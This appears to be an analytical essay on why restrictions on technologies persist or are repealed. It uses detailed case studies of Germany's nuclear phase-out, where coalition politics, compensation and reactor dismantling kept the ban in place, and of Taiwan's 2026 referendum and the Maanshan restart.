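Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban is worth $10 a year to each of 20 million people and costs five companies $30 million a year each. The public gains $200 million a year and the companies lose $150 million, so the ban is worthwhile overall. But hardly anyone will attend a meeting to protect $10, whereas each company could sensibly spend millions on lobbying. Patashnik and Zelizer make the same general point about policies with widely spread benefits. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* argues that researchers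 have concentrated on benefits and should expect burdens, including restrictions on behaviour, to produce feedback too. In *When Policies Undo Themselves*, Jacobs and Weaver (2014) describe one way this can happen, when a policy imposes unanticipated losses on groups that are already organised.

The main exception is a ban that somebody profits from. *What Makes Reform Happen*, a 1983 Cato Institute essay, goes further and argues that each new regulation tends to create special interests whose survival depends on it. On this view, restrictions have plenty of defenders, and the ones that serve the public least may be the hardest to remove. Margarine is a good example, since American dairy farmers defended taxes and bans on it for decades, and Wisconsin did not allow shops to sell it coloured yellow until 1967. Airline regulation fits less well, because Congress deregulated the airlines even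 though the established carriers had much to lose.

It matters a lot whether a substitute exists and who sells it. A ban on one kind of light bulb helps companies that make another kind, but a ban on a technology with no close substitute has to rely on people who support it out of conviction, and their enthusiasm may fade.

A ban may also get rid of its own opponents. Companies that can no longer sell a product may close or move into other work, and after some years nobody is left to pay the lobbyists. Something like this happened to the airlines that could not adapt to competition. But Patashnik warns that losers "cannot be counted on to vanish without another fight", and that new actors may arrive with their own reasons for undoing a reform. Kelman, who helped lead the reform of government purchasing in the 1990s, agrees with Patashnik that the old interest groups in that field survived,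 including lawyers who made a living by challenging contract awards.

The argument seems to hold only when a ban covers most of what a company sells and the company has no market abroad. A diversified company can lose one product and keep its lobbyists. Banks survived Dodd-Frank, and 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it in the first quarter of 2011. An AI pause would probably leave its opponents in business too, because developers could keep selling their existing models. Even a specialised company may survive for several years, possibly long enough for an election to bring its allies to power.

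### Lost equipment and lost skills

Destroying equipment can protect a restriction even if nobody changes their mind about it, because it raises R in the repeal condition. German power companies, for instance, have been dismantling their closed reactors. Skills also disappear as engineers retire, suppliers turn to other products and regulators forget how to license a plant.

This explanation predicts that the state of the equipment matters more than the age of the law. A ten-year-old ban should be fairly easy to reverse if the plants are idle but maintained, and much harder if they have been demolished. It also predicts that a moratorium will be less secure than a phase-out, because owners who expect a halt to be temporary have a reason to keep their plants ready to restart.

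Restrictions on some technologies get little of this protection. Software and chemical recipes are easy to store, and if other countries keep using a technology, a government that changes its mind can buy equipment and hire experts from abroad.

New investment, like destruction, can make a restriction harder to repeal. Companies that have spent heavily on complying with a rule, or on a substitute for what it restricts, lose money if the rule is removed. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the key question for Dodd-Frank was whether banks would reorganise in ways that were costly to reverse. Banks did begin to separate some of their trading operations. But they seemed to want a weaker law, because full repeal would have created uncertainty and full enforcement would have limited some of their most profitable business. Such investment may therefore prevent a restriction's repeal without keeping it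 strict.

### Delegation to independent bodies

A government can also try to put a decision out of its successors' reach. Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. A government that is free to choose will be tempted to allow some unexpected inflation to reduce unemployment. People come to expect this, so inflation rises without reducing unemployment. One remedy is to delegate the decision to somebody who feels the temptation less. *A Graphical Exposition of the Inconsistency of Optimal Monetary Plans* (Steindl, 2006) shows that a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does, comes close to the result of a binding rule.

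By analogy, a restriction should last longer if the agency running it is committed to its purpose, has its own income, and has leaders whom a new government cannot easily dismiss. Patashnik and Zelizer describe two American attempts at this, both of which have since been abolished or weakened. The Affordable Care Act's cost-control board was meant to draw up savings plans for Medicare that would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative, but Congress abolished the board before it ever met. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 a new acting director told staff to stop nearly all work, and that July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding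 from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

Central banks have done better, perhaps because investors react quickly when a government threatens them. Delegating a restriction to an independent agency makes it harder to remove, but a determined government can attack the agency's independence first and then the restriction.

### Low attention

Freitas-Groff attributes the long life of referendum laws to people no longer paying attention to them. A restriction could last for the same reason without any of these protections. A government expects little gain from lifting a restriction that nobody is asking it to remove, so it spends its limited time on something else.

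Public inattention protects a restriction better against repeal than against gradual weakening. Voters may forget about a rule, but the companies that lose money because of it don't, and they can ask for small exemptions that few voters will notice. The 1986 US tax reform lost much of its effect this way.

Attention can also return suddenly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Patashnik and Zelizer discuss, found that policies tend to stay the same for long periods and then change in bursts, often after somebody has persuaded politicians to see an issue differently. Their theory describes many policies together and cannot predict which one will change next. But it implies that 20 quiet years are poor evidence that a restriction would survive a crisis. If only low attention protected it, a government could repeal it in the first serious energy shortage or war. A restriction is more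 likely to survive if the old technology would take ten years to rebuild, because repeal would not relieve the shortage before the next election.

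## Why does Germany's phase-out stand when its chancellor calls it a mistake?

Germany's phase-out survives mainly because the conservatives who regret it govern with Social Democrats who do not, and because the owners of the closed reactors no longer want to run them. Each year of dismantling also makes the phase-out harder to reverse. These protections did not exist at first. A conservative government undid much of the policy in 2010, and its chancellor restored it a few months later.

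### Four laws in twenty years

In June 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government, a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens, reached an agreement with the large utilities. The agreement gave each reactor a quota of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. A 2002 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act made the quotas law and banned new plants, but it set no closing dates. Owners could transfer quota between plants or run a plant at reduced output to use up its quota more slowly, so they could wait for a friendlier government. Only two reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in the next eight years.

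When Angela Merkel became chancellor in 2005, her Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies (CSU) wanted the reactors to run for longer, but they were governing with the SPD, and the partners agreed to leave the phase-out law unchanged. In 2009 the conservatives formed a new coalition with the Free Democrats (FDP), who also favoured nuclear power. Late in 2010 that coalition extended the operating lives of the 17 remaining reactors by an average of 12 years.

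That extension had been in force for about three months when the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011. Merkel suspended it within days, and a new amendment followed that summer. According to the German government's annual report on dismantling, *Bericht nach § 7 des Transparenzgesetzes* (2025), eight reactors lost the right to operate on 6 August 2011. The other nine got individual closing dates, the last of them at the end of 2022. The Bundestag passed the amendment by 513 votes to 79, with the conservatives, the FDP, the SPD and the Greens all in favour. Only the governing parties had voted for the 2002 law. These two laws fit the American finding that one-party laws are more exposed to repeal quite well, though two cases are weak evidence for it.

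The next challenge to the phase-out came when Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's SPD was governing with the Greens and the FDP. The FDP wanted the last three reactors to run into 2024, while the Greens would accept only keeping two of them in reserve for a short period. Scholz ordered that all three could run until 15 April 2023, and the law that followed limited them to the fuel they already had. They closed on that date.

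### What the state owed the utilities

Fixed closing dates meant that some owners could not use the quotas they had received in 2002. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, lost the most. Both reactors it ran in Germany closed in 2011, so it ran no plant there that could use their quotas.

In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the state owed companies compensation for quotas from the negotiated exit that they could no longer use. The state also owed some compensation for investments that owners had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. The companies had no right to payment for the extra years, which the court treated as a political concession that they had not earned. This distinction matters for anyone designing a restriction, because the German state paid much more for breaking the terms of a negotiated exit than for withdrawing a recent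 concession.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. In September 2020 the court found that it had never taken effect and told parliament to act again. The government settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion: €1,425 million for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for PreussenElektra, the nuclear subsidiary of E.ON. In return the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case against Germany.

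Did the money buy their acquiescence? It ended the litigation, but the companies had started preparing to dismantle their reactors years earlier. The Bundesregierung report shows that EnBW applied for permission to dismantle Neckarwestheim 2 in July 2016, before the first ruling. Applications for Emsland, Grohnde and Brokdorf followed by the end of 2017. Nor does the size of the payments match the owners' later attitudes, since PreussenElektra received by far the least and has shown no more interest in a restart than the others. (An application is weak evidence of contentment, because the law was going to close the plants anyway.)

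A separate bargain over nuclear waste may have done more to keep the companies from returning. In 2017 the owners paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took responsibility for storing their waste. The environment ministry (BMUV) points out in *Argumente gegen eine Wiederinbetriebnahme der abgeschalteten Atomkraftwerke* that this deal covers a fixed quantity of waste for each operator. Waste from a restarted reactor would fall outside it. A company that returned to nuclear power would therefore take on again the kind of liability it had paid heavily to get rid of.

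### From demanding a halt to voting against one

In opposition, the conservatives tried to keep a restart possible. Regensburger Nachrichten reported that CDU and CSU members of parliament wanted a moratorium on dismantling the last three reactors until a newly elected government could decide their future. Before the February 2025 election, the CDU was still promoting plans to reactivate some plants, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*. The coalition agreement did not include the idea. "The SPD did not want that and we had to accept that," Merz said.

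Merz called the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake" when he spoke to a business audience in Dessau in January 2026. According to NEI Magazine, he added that Germany should at least have kept its last reactors on the grid, and that acceptable energy prices would now require permanent subsidies from the federal budget. By March he was calling the decision "irreversible". Brussels Signal reported that month that other CDU politicians were less resigned, including a former minister who wanted to lift the ban on new plants so that companies could build small reactors.

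The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, also belongs to the CDU. When energy supplies tightened in November 2026, she planned to bring coal and oil plants back from the reserve for a limited time, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). She could do this because their owners had kept the plants usable. Germany has no such reserve of nuclear plants, and since 2017 the Atomic Energy Act has required owners to dismantle closed reactors without delay.

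The Alternative for Germany (AfD) has pressed hardest for a restart. In one 2026 motion, it asked the government to make nuclear power legal again and stop dismantling reactors. In another, it asked for an immediate halt to dismantling at nine reactors and for an expert commission to rank them by how much effort each would take to restart. In May, the CDU and CSU joined the SPD, the Greens and the Left in the Bundestag's economic committee to reject both. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records the committee's debate, in which the conservatives called a return to nuclear power a debate for show and added that dismantling had gone too far for a quick return.

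These votes are poor evidence of what the CDU would do if it were free to choose. The conservatives had reasons to reject the motions whatever they thought of the contents, because Merz refuses to work with the AfD and German coalition partners customarily vote together.

Public opinion does not explain the phase-out's survival either. In a March 2025 survey of 1,007 people for the price-comparison site Verivox, 55% favoured a return to nuclear power and 36% opposed it (reproduced in Statista's *Befürworten Sie den Wiedereinstieg von Deutschland in die Atomkraft?*, 2025). Respondents did not have to say how much they would pay for a return. Germany has also lost influence as an example. In 2024 a Spanish clean-energy lobbyist defended Spain's phase-out to Heatmap News by saying that Spain was following Germany (*Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*, 2026). Parties that favour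 nuclear power won Spain's general election in November 2026.

### What did the closures cost?

Merz complains about generating capacity and prices, but in the best-known academic estimate, most of the harm comes from deaths caused by air pollution. For that estimate, three economists used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to simulate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. In practice, coal and gas plants, along with imports, replaced most of the lost output.

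Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first estimated, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from extra deaths, about 1,100 a year according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Those figures imply a value of nearly $8 million per death. Their journal version (2022) gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. People often cite the older, larger number.

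The companies did not bear most of this cost. The working paper also found that the phase-out raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at their customers' expense (World Nuclear News, *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*). A utility that owned coal plants as well as reactors could presumably recover some of its losses this way.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. One of the two main replies is that their calculation takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, whereas many supporters of the phase-out believe that closing reactors helped build the market and political support for renewables. If they are right, some of the extra coal burned in the 2010s led to less coal later, and the estimate of the phase-out's cost is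 too high. This is hard to test because the renewable subsidies began before Fukushima and had other supporters.

The other reply is that average costs miss what opponents of nuclear power fear. In the Bundestag environment committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), SPD members argue that the last three reactors had gone 14 years without a thorough periodic safety review, that reactors can become targets in a war, and that Germany still has no permanent store for its most radioactive waste. But the working paper compared its total of $12 billion a year with published estimates of accident and waste costs, and even the largest estimates were far lower. The range in the study's published version leaves a smaller margin. On balance, the study makes a good case that Germany closed its reactors and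 its coal plants in the wrong order, at least for the 2010s. Its yearly figure should not be applied to 2026, because the pollution cost falls as coal plants close.

### How much is left to restart?

Whether restarting the reactors is worthwhile depends on what it would cost now, and so on how much of each reactor remains. The losses from closing them don't change that, even if the closure was a costly mistake. The table mostly shows the reactors' state at the end of 2024, based on the Bundesregierung report. The details for Isar 2 also draw on the BMUV paper.

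| Reactor | Right to generate ended | First dismantling permit | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emsland | April 2023 | September 2024 | Preparations to remove the parts inside the reactor vessel |
| Isar 2 | April 2023 | March 2024 | All four main coolant pumps and the main steam pipes removed |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | April 2023 | April 2023 | Main coolant pipes cut from the reactor vessel |
| Brokdorf | December 2021 | October 2024 | Cooling circuit decontaminated |
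| Grohnde | December 2021 | December 2023 | Removal of the main steam pipes under way |
| Krümmel | August 2011 | June 2024 | Cutting up of the reactor's internal parts just begun |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | August 2011 | February 2017 | Reactor vessel and all large components removed |

Krümmel and Neckarwestheim 1 lost the right to operate on the same day, but workers had removed the reactor vessel at one plant before they began cutting up the inside of the vessel at the other. A plant's closing date is therefore a poor guide to how reversible the closure is. Dismantling has continued since 2024. RWE blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025, and Grohnde received its second dismantling permit in May 2026.

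Supporters of a restart think the remaining damage can be repaired. In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to Merz and Reiche that reactivation was "a technically feasible and sensible option" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The study they relied on, by the Chicago consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, concluded that up to 14 reactors could return. It assumed that dismantling would stop and preparations begin in January 2027, but the committee votes in May made that schedule unlikely.

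In a set of questions to the government, *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke*, the AfD politicians Schmidt, Holm and colleagues (2026) cite Radiant's estimate that restarting 12 gigawatts of capacity would cost about €19 billion, or €1.6 billion per gigawatt. The industry association KernD has given a similar figure for the most recently closed plants, €1 billion to €3 billion each, and said the work would take about three years.

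The Greens reject these numbers. They told the Bundestag committee that the estimates came from lobby groups, not operators, and that a restart would in effect mean building new plants. They compared it to Flamanville 3 in France, whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion. At about 1.6 gigawatts, that plant cost nearly €15 billion per gigawatt, around nine times Radiant's estimate for Germany. For the newest German reactors, the cost of a restart probably lies between the two figures, since their buildings, sites and grid connections still exist. But nobody has published an estimate based on the owners' records, and projects of this kind rarely cost less than first estimated.

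A restart would also need new law. Renneberg (2025), a former head of nuclear safety at the environment ministry, argues in an opinion published by an anti-nuclear group that parliament could not simply delete the closing dates. Once a licence to generate has lapsed, an operator has to apply for another, and the authorities have to examine the plant. According to the BMUV paper, a new licence would also require an environmental assessment involving other European countries and compliance with today's safety standards, which the old reactors could hardly meet in full. Even halting the dismantling would require an amendment. The owners hold valid dismantling permits that the state cannot easily take away, and the ministry expects that they would want compensation for stopping. Germany might then have to pay the same companies twice, first for closing the reactors and later for not demolishing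 them. Social Democrats or Greens have run this ministry since 2013, so its paper argues against a restart, but the main legal obstacles it lists are real.

### Dismantling, the Social Democrats or the owners?

All three barriers are present today, so the current situation cannot show which matters most. Earlier episodes are more helpful because the conditions differed.

| Period | Chancellor's party | Coalition partners | Reactors | Owners | Result |
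|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | CDU | SPD, against longer lives | Running | Wanted longer lives | Phase-out kept |
| 2009–2010 | CDU | FDP, in favour | Running | Wanted longer lives | 12 more years on average |
| 2022 | SPD | Greens against, FDP in favour | Three running | Preparing to close | Three and a half more months |
| 2025–2026 | CDU | SPD, against a restart | Partly dismantled | Not interested | Phase-out kept |

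The first two rows come close to an experiment, because the chancellor, the reactors and the owners' wishes stayed the same, but the result changed when the SPD left the government. In 2022 the reactors were still running during a severe energy crisis, and a coalition that included the Greens kept them open for only a few more months. The physical destruction of reactors cannot explain either outcome. A coalition partner's veto does not fully explain the history either, because Merkel reversed course in 2011 without changing partners, after the Fukushima disaster transformed the politics of nuclear power.

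The ban on new reactors also suggests that the SPD's veto matters. Parts of the CDU want to lift the ban, and doing so would cost the state almost nothing and would not depend on any old equipment having survived, yet it remains in force. In March 2026, DW reported, SPD environment minister Schneider rejected a return to nuclear power, arguing that "consequences should be drawn" when a risky technology still depends on state support after three-quarters of a century.

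Even without the veto, a restart would need a company willing to run the plants. PreussenElektra wants to finish the nuclear part of dismantling Grohnde by the mid-2030s so that it can use the site for other projects, according to Energy Market Price (2026). EnBW's *Rückbau von Kernkraftwerken* (2026) registers a lobbying interest in rules for "safe and efficient" dismantling. RWE (2026) describes its nuclear subsidiary, which has about 1,200 staff, as a decommissioning business, and its chief executive, Markus Krebber, has said that small reactors are not a feasible investment for a private company. In Taiwan, by contrast, the closed plants belong to a state-owned utility, which the government can direct.

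According to World Nuclear News, the former managers accept that the present owners have no interest in a restart "under the current framework", but argue that only nuclear law is keeping other investors away. The trade journal atw (2025) published a proposal to reactivate closed plants, and the proposal's promoters had worked with the reactor suppliers Framatome and Westinghouse. But suppliers earn money from building work whether or not the finished plant is profitable, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence that a restart would be profitable than an investor's would be. The other two barriers also partly explain the owners' reluctance. A company that expects the SPD or the Greens to return to government, and has already sold or scrapped its coolant pumps, has little reason to spend money on a reactor.

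The SPD's veto most likely decided the matter in 2025. Even without it, a restart would probably have needed public money or a new operator because of the owners' attitude. Dismantling was the weakest barrier then, at least for the last three reactors, but it may well be the strongest by the early 2030s. Merz's word "irreversible" was therefore accurate enough about his coalition but premature about the physical state of the reactors.

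An independent survey of each reactor, with access to the owners' records, could provide better evidence of whether repair costs are closer to Radiant's figure or to Flamanville's. Parliament could test the owners' explanation by legalizing restarts, allowing the plants to be sold and asking for binding offers without a subsidy. If nobody bid, the law would not have been the main obstacle. A government with neither the SPD nor the Greens would test the veto, but the next regular election is not due until early 2029. By then a failure to restart the old reactors would reveal little, because much more of them will have been dismantled. The ban on new reactors would still provide a fair test, since a new majority could lift it quickly whatever the condition of the old ones.

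## Why did Taiwan vote to end its phase-out eighteen months after the last reactor closed?

Taiwanese voters had already rejected the phase-out in 2018, by a margin similar to that of November 2026. The reactors closed anyway, because each licence ran out and nobody renewed it. The larger changes between the two votes were political. Opposition parties had won control of the legislature, and the president, whose party had closed the reactors, had become willing to restart some of them.

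### Lungmen, a goal and a deadline

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. Its rival, the Kuomintang (KMT), governed Taiwan when the six reactors that have operated on the island were built at Chinshan, Kuosheng and Maanshan. Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) explains that opposing the reactors was also a way for the DPP to challenge an authoritarian government's model of development.

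The DPP first won the presidency in 2000, and that October it halted work on a fourth plant, Lungmen. The KMT still had a majority in the legislature, and the constitutional court ruled that the cabinet should have involved the legislature in the decision. Work resumed in February 2001, less than four months after the halt. In 2014, after the Fukushima disaster and large protests in Taipei, a KMT government stopped work on the nearly finished plant, although the party favoured nuclear power. This halt has lasted much longer than the first, and a referendum to open the plant failed in 2021.

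The first DPP government had more lasting success with a vaguer measure. Article 23 of the Basic Environment Act of 2002 requires the government to make plans for gradually becoming a "nuclear-free homeland", but it sets no date and does not require any plant to close. The article survived eight years under a KMT president and is still law, probably because it has never burdened anyone enough to be worth repealing.

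In 2016 the DPP won both the presidency and the legislature, and this time it amended the Electricity Act to require every nuclear plant to stop by 2025. Opponents forced a referendum on that requirement, held alongside local elections on 24 November 2018. Voters repealed it by 5,895,560 votes to 4,014,215, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

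### Why the reactors closed anyway

The clause ceased to be law on 2 December 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Taipower applies to restart Maanshan plant*. Three days later, the licence of the oldest reactor, Chinshan 1, expired. The licences of the other five reactors expired over the next six and a half years, ending with Maanshan 2's on 17 May 2025.

Removing the deadline from the Electricity Act made little difference because each reactor's 40-year licence would still expire, the last in May 2025. To run a reactor for longer, its owner, the state-owned Taiwan Power Company (Taipower), had to apply for a renewal at least five years before the licence expired, and the nuclear regulator had to approve it. By the time of the 2018 vote, it was too late to apply for Chinshan and Kuosheng. Only Maanshan could still qualify, if Taipower applied by July 2019 for one reactor and May 2020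 for the other.

In January 2019, two months after the public voted to remove the phase-out deadline, the economy minister, Shen Jong-chin, ruled out any licence extensions or restarts, citing "strong public objection". The government had complied with the referendum by removing the deadline, but each reactor still closed on the day its licence expired.

Licence expiry therefore favours a restriction by default. Restrictions usually weaken when governments neglect them, but Taiwan's reactors had to close when their licences expired, so a government that wanted them closed only had to avoid applying for renewal.

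A restriction's chance of surviving can depend heavily on what happens by default. Suppose three bodies each have an even and independent chance of acting. A restriction that stays unless all three act to end it has a one-in-eight chance of ending, while one that lapses unless all three act to renew it has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. In Taiwan, the ministry and Taipower answered to the same cabinet and would probably have acted together, leaving two independent decisions and raising the chance of all three acting to one in four. But that cabinet wanted the reactors closed, so its chance of acting was far below even.

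### The legislature removes the default

In January 2024 the DPP's Lai Ching-te won the presidency, but his party lost its majority in the legislature. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together had enough votes to change the law. In May 2025, days before Maanshan 2 closed, they amended the Nuclear Reactor Facilities Regulation Act to let reactors run for 60 years instead of 40.

The amendment also dropped the rule that an owner had to seek an extension before the old licence expired, according to *公投第22案11/28投票 廢除非核家園怎麼投？* (2026), a referendum guide from the Taiwanese news site 報新聞. This was probably the more important change. It came far too late to keep Maanshan running without a break, but it allowed a reactor whose licence had expired to get another one later.

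The opposition parties then put Maanshan to a referendum on 23 August 2025. Nearly three-quarters of those who voted wanted the plant to continue operating if the regulator found no safety concern, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

Preparations for a restart continued regardless. 愛傳媒's *【九合一選舉】743萬票挺廢非核家園！* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the economy ministry approved a Taipower study of the closed plants. The study found a restart feasible at Kuosheng and Maanshan, but not at Chinshan, where workers had already removed important equipment.

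Lai announced in March 2026 that restart plans for both plants would go to the regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. According to the Taipei Times, he told business leaders that the government was responding to the change in the law, economic growth, the demand for low-carbon electricity and the needs of AI. But he also said Taiwan could keep its electricity supply stable until 2032 without nuclear power, with more than 10% of capacity to spare.

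Taipower submitted its plan for Maanshan later that month but has not yet submitted one for Kuosheng. The commission finished its review in September, after site inspections and consultation with local residents, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). When Taiwan voted again in November, the government that had closed Maanshan had been formally working to reopen it for eight months.

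### Two referendums fifteen months apart

The KMT proposed the next referendum, and the legislature approved it by 59 votes to 51 in August 2026. Voters would decide whether the government should turn to nuclear power to boost the economy and so end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy.

The 2025 figures below come from the Central Election Commission's official results table, *114年全國性公民投票案第21案投開票結果表* (2025). The commission certified the 2026 result on 4 December. SETN's *審議廢「非核家園」結果！中選會正式宣告通過* (2026) reports the certified vote totals, which match the preliminary count exactly. The 2026 turnout figure comes from Joule Post.

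| | 23 August 2025 | 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local elections on the same day | No | Yes |
| Eligible voters | 20,002,091 | 20,003,835 |
| Turnout | 29.53% | 62.79% |
| Yes votes | 4,341,432 | 7,434,677 |
| No votes | 1,511,693 | 4,557,768 |
| Yes share of valid votes | 74.17% | 61.99% |
| Yes votes needed for the quorum | 5,000,523 | 5,000,959 |
| Yes votes as a share of all eligible voters | 21.70% | 37.17% |
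| Result | Failed | Passed |

The less popular proposal passed. The yes votes had to outnumber the no votes as well as meet the one-quarter quorum. If turnout counts only valid votes, the quorum condition is

turnout × yes share ≥ 25%

The August 2025 proposal won 74.17% of the vote. At that share, it needed a turnout of about 34% to pass, but only 29% of the electorate cast a valid vote. The 2026 proposal needed a turnout of about 40% and got 60%. If turnout had stayed at the 2025 level, the 2026 proposal would have needed a yes share of about 85%.

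Between the two votes, the yes side gained about 3.09 million votes and the no side about 3.05 million. This nearly even net gain lowered the yes side's share of the vote but allowed the proposal to meet the quorum. Some opponents probably stayed home in 2025 because they expected the proposal to fall short of the quorum. In 2026, many of them would have gone to the polls anyway to vote for a mayor.

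We can't know how the Maanshan question would have done on an election day, since the two questions differed. But the proposal fell short by about 660,000 yes votes. If an election had brought out another six million voters, it would have needed the support of just 11% of them.

Both parties understood that the timing of referendums mattered. After the 2018 vote, the DPP used its majority to move referendums to separate days from elections. The KMT tried to reverse this through a referendum in December 2021, but voters rejected the proposal by 51% to 49% (Taipei Times, 2021). In 2025 the new legislature restored same-day voting by amending the law. That amendment may have contributed more to the 2026 result than any argument about energy.

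Comparing 2018 with 2026 is a better way to judge whether opinion changed, because both referendums took place alongside local elections. The yes share rose from 59.5% to 62%, a small change for a period that included a surge in gas prices and the AI boom.

Even this comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded differently. In 2018 voters struck out a specific clause, whereas the 2026 question combined nuclear power with economic revival. A coalition of anti-nuclear groups called the 2026 question vague and leading, and said that many people had learned of the vote only from the official election bulletin (Liu 2026, *核電公投通過 廢核平台：公投不是空白授權*). The coalition was on the losing side, but Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, described the campaign in much the same way. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the subject barely appeared even in KMT leaflets,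 and that the party wanted it on the ballot to bring out its supporters for the local elections.

### What the result requires

*核電公投通過後呢？* (Lin, 2026) explains that Taiwan's Referendum Act treats a vote on a law differently from a vote on a policy. If voters reject a law, it lapses on the third day after the official announcement, which is how the 2025 deadline was repealed. The 2026 question concerned a policy, so no law lapsed, and the 2002 nuclear-free goal remains in the Basic Environment Act until the legislature removes it.

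After a policy vote, the president or the responsible agencies must take the measures necessary to carry out the result, and the executive may not change course on the matter for two years. That period runs past the presidential election due in January 2028. However, the law sets no deadline for restarting a reactor, and it is unclear how little a government could do and still comply.

The vote also does not shorten the safety process. Taipower expects its inspections of Maanshan to take 18 to 24 months. If they began when the commission approved the plan in late September 2026, they would end between March and September 2028. The regulator must review the findings before it can issue a new licence. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has named 2028 as the earliest possible date, which leaves little room for delay.

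| Plant | Closed | Condition in November 2026 | Earliest restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinshan | 2018–2019 | Important equipment removed | Judged not feasible |
| Kuosheng | 2021–2023 | Spent fuel moving from the site's crowded storage to dry casks | 2029 |
| Maanshan | 2024–2025 | Restart plan approved, inspections to complete | 2028 |
| Lungmen | Never opened | Mothballed, with its fuel shipped out in 2021 | None planned |

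Kuosheng may have survived partly because of poor planning. According to 愛傳媒, more than a thousand spent fuel assemblies were still inside its reactors because the dry storage site opened only in 2026. A reactor can hardly be dismantled with fuel in it, so the delay kept the equipment in place. In Germany, the owners had emptied their last reactors and begun dismantling them within about two years.

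### Gas, chips or control of the legislature?

Supporters of nuclear power mostly cite Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel. Liquefied natural gas produced about 48% of the island's electricity in 2025, while renewables produced 13% against a target of 20%. Even opponents of a restart accept that this dependence is a weakness. *Taiwan's Nuclear Phase-out* (Chao, Wei and Yang, 2026) points out that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised gas prices. It also describes pressure from American officials, who worry that China could blockade the island.

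Storage is the clearest part of this argument. In March 2026 Taiwan had enough gas for 12 to 14 days, while Taipower's planned order of nuclear fuel would last at least 18 months. But Joule Post calculates that Maanshan's two reactors would generate only about 15 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 5% of Taiwan's electricity. If all of that replaced gas, gas would still supply about 43%.

Maanshan is also small relative to the growing demand from chip factories and data centres. The economy ministry expects electricity use to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2035, or some 7 to 8 terawatt-hours a year at first, so the plant would cover about two years of growth. The KMT therefore argued for more than a restart. In its statement of reasons, which the Central Election Commission (2026) published with the question, the party proposed new reactors at the Lungmen site to supply AI and chip companies.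 It also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk in support of nuclear power.

The law changed only after the opposition won a majority in the legislature. Neither gas dependence nor electricity demand alone can explain the reversal. Gas prices rose sharply in 2022, but Kuosheng's second reactor still closed on schedule in March 2023, when the DPP held both the presidency and the legislature. Public opinion was not enough either, as the aftermath of the 2018 vote showed.

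The legislature could allow Taipower to apply for a new licence, but the company and the economy ministry answer to the cabinet, so a restart also required the DPP to change its position. The Global Taiwan Institute dates the first signs of that change to May 2024, when Lai took office, a year before the amendment. This suggests that the legislature did not simply force the president to change course. The amendment may also have made the change easier for Lai, because he could present the restart plan as complying with a law the other parties had passed.

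His party had still not committed to a restart in September 2026. Chuang Jui-hsiung, one of its leaders in the legislature, said that demand from AI and chip companies justified a review, but that it was too early to say the government had decided on a restart. He said voters would settle the matter. When the KMT demanded an apology, Chuang asked whether it would also demand one from its own former presidential candidates who had campaigned against nuclear power, according to the Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026).

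On this evidence, control of the legislature and the president's shift were both necessary, and worries about fuel and electricity demand made both more likely. The referendum was the least necessary step, since Taipower had applied for the restart eight months earlier. Its main effect is probably to make the restart harder to abandon, because a government that did so would have to explain why it was ignoring 7.4 million votes.

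### Earthquakes, waste and war

Opponents' most specific objection is that Maanshan stands next to the Hengchun Fault. Chao and colleagues add that the plant has a history of fires and blackouts, and doubt that any reinforcement could guarantee its safety. Taipower must submit a seismic assessment before it can get a licence, so the regulator will have to consider the fault. Such a review can end in refusal, as it did in 2024 when Japan's regulator rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

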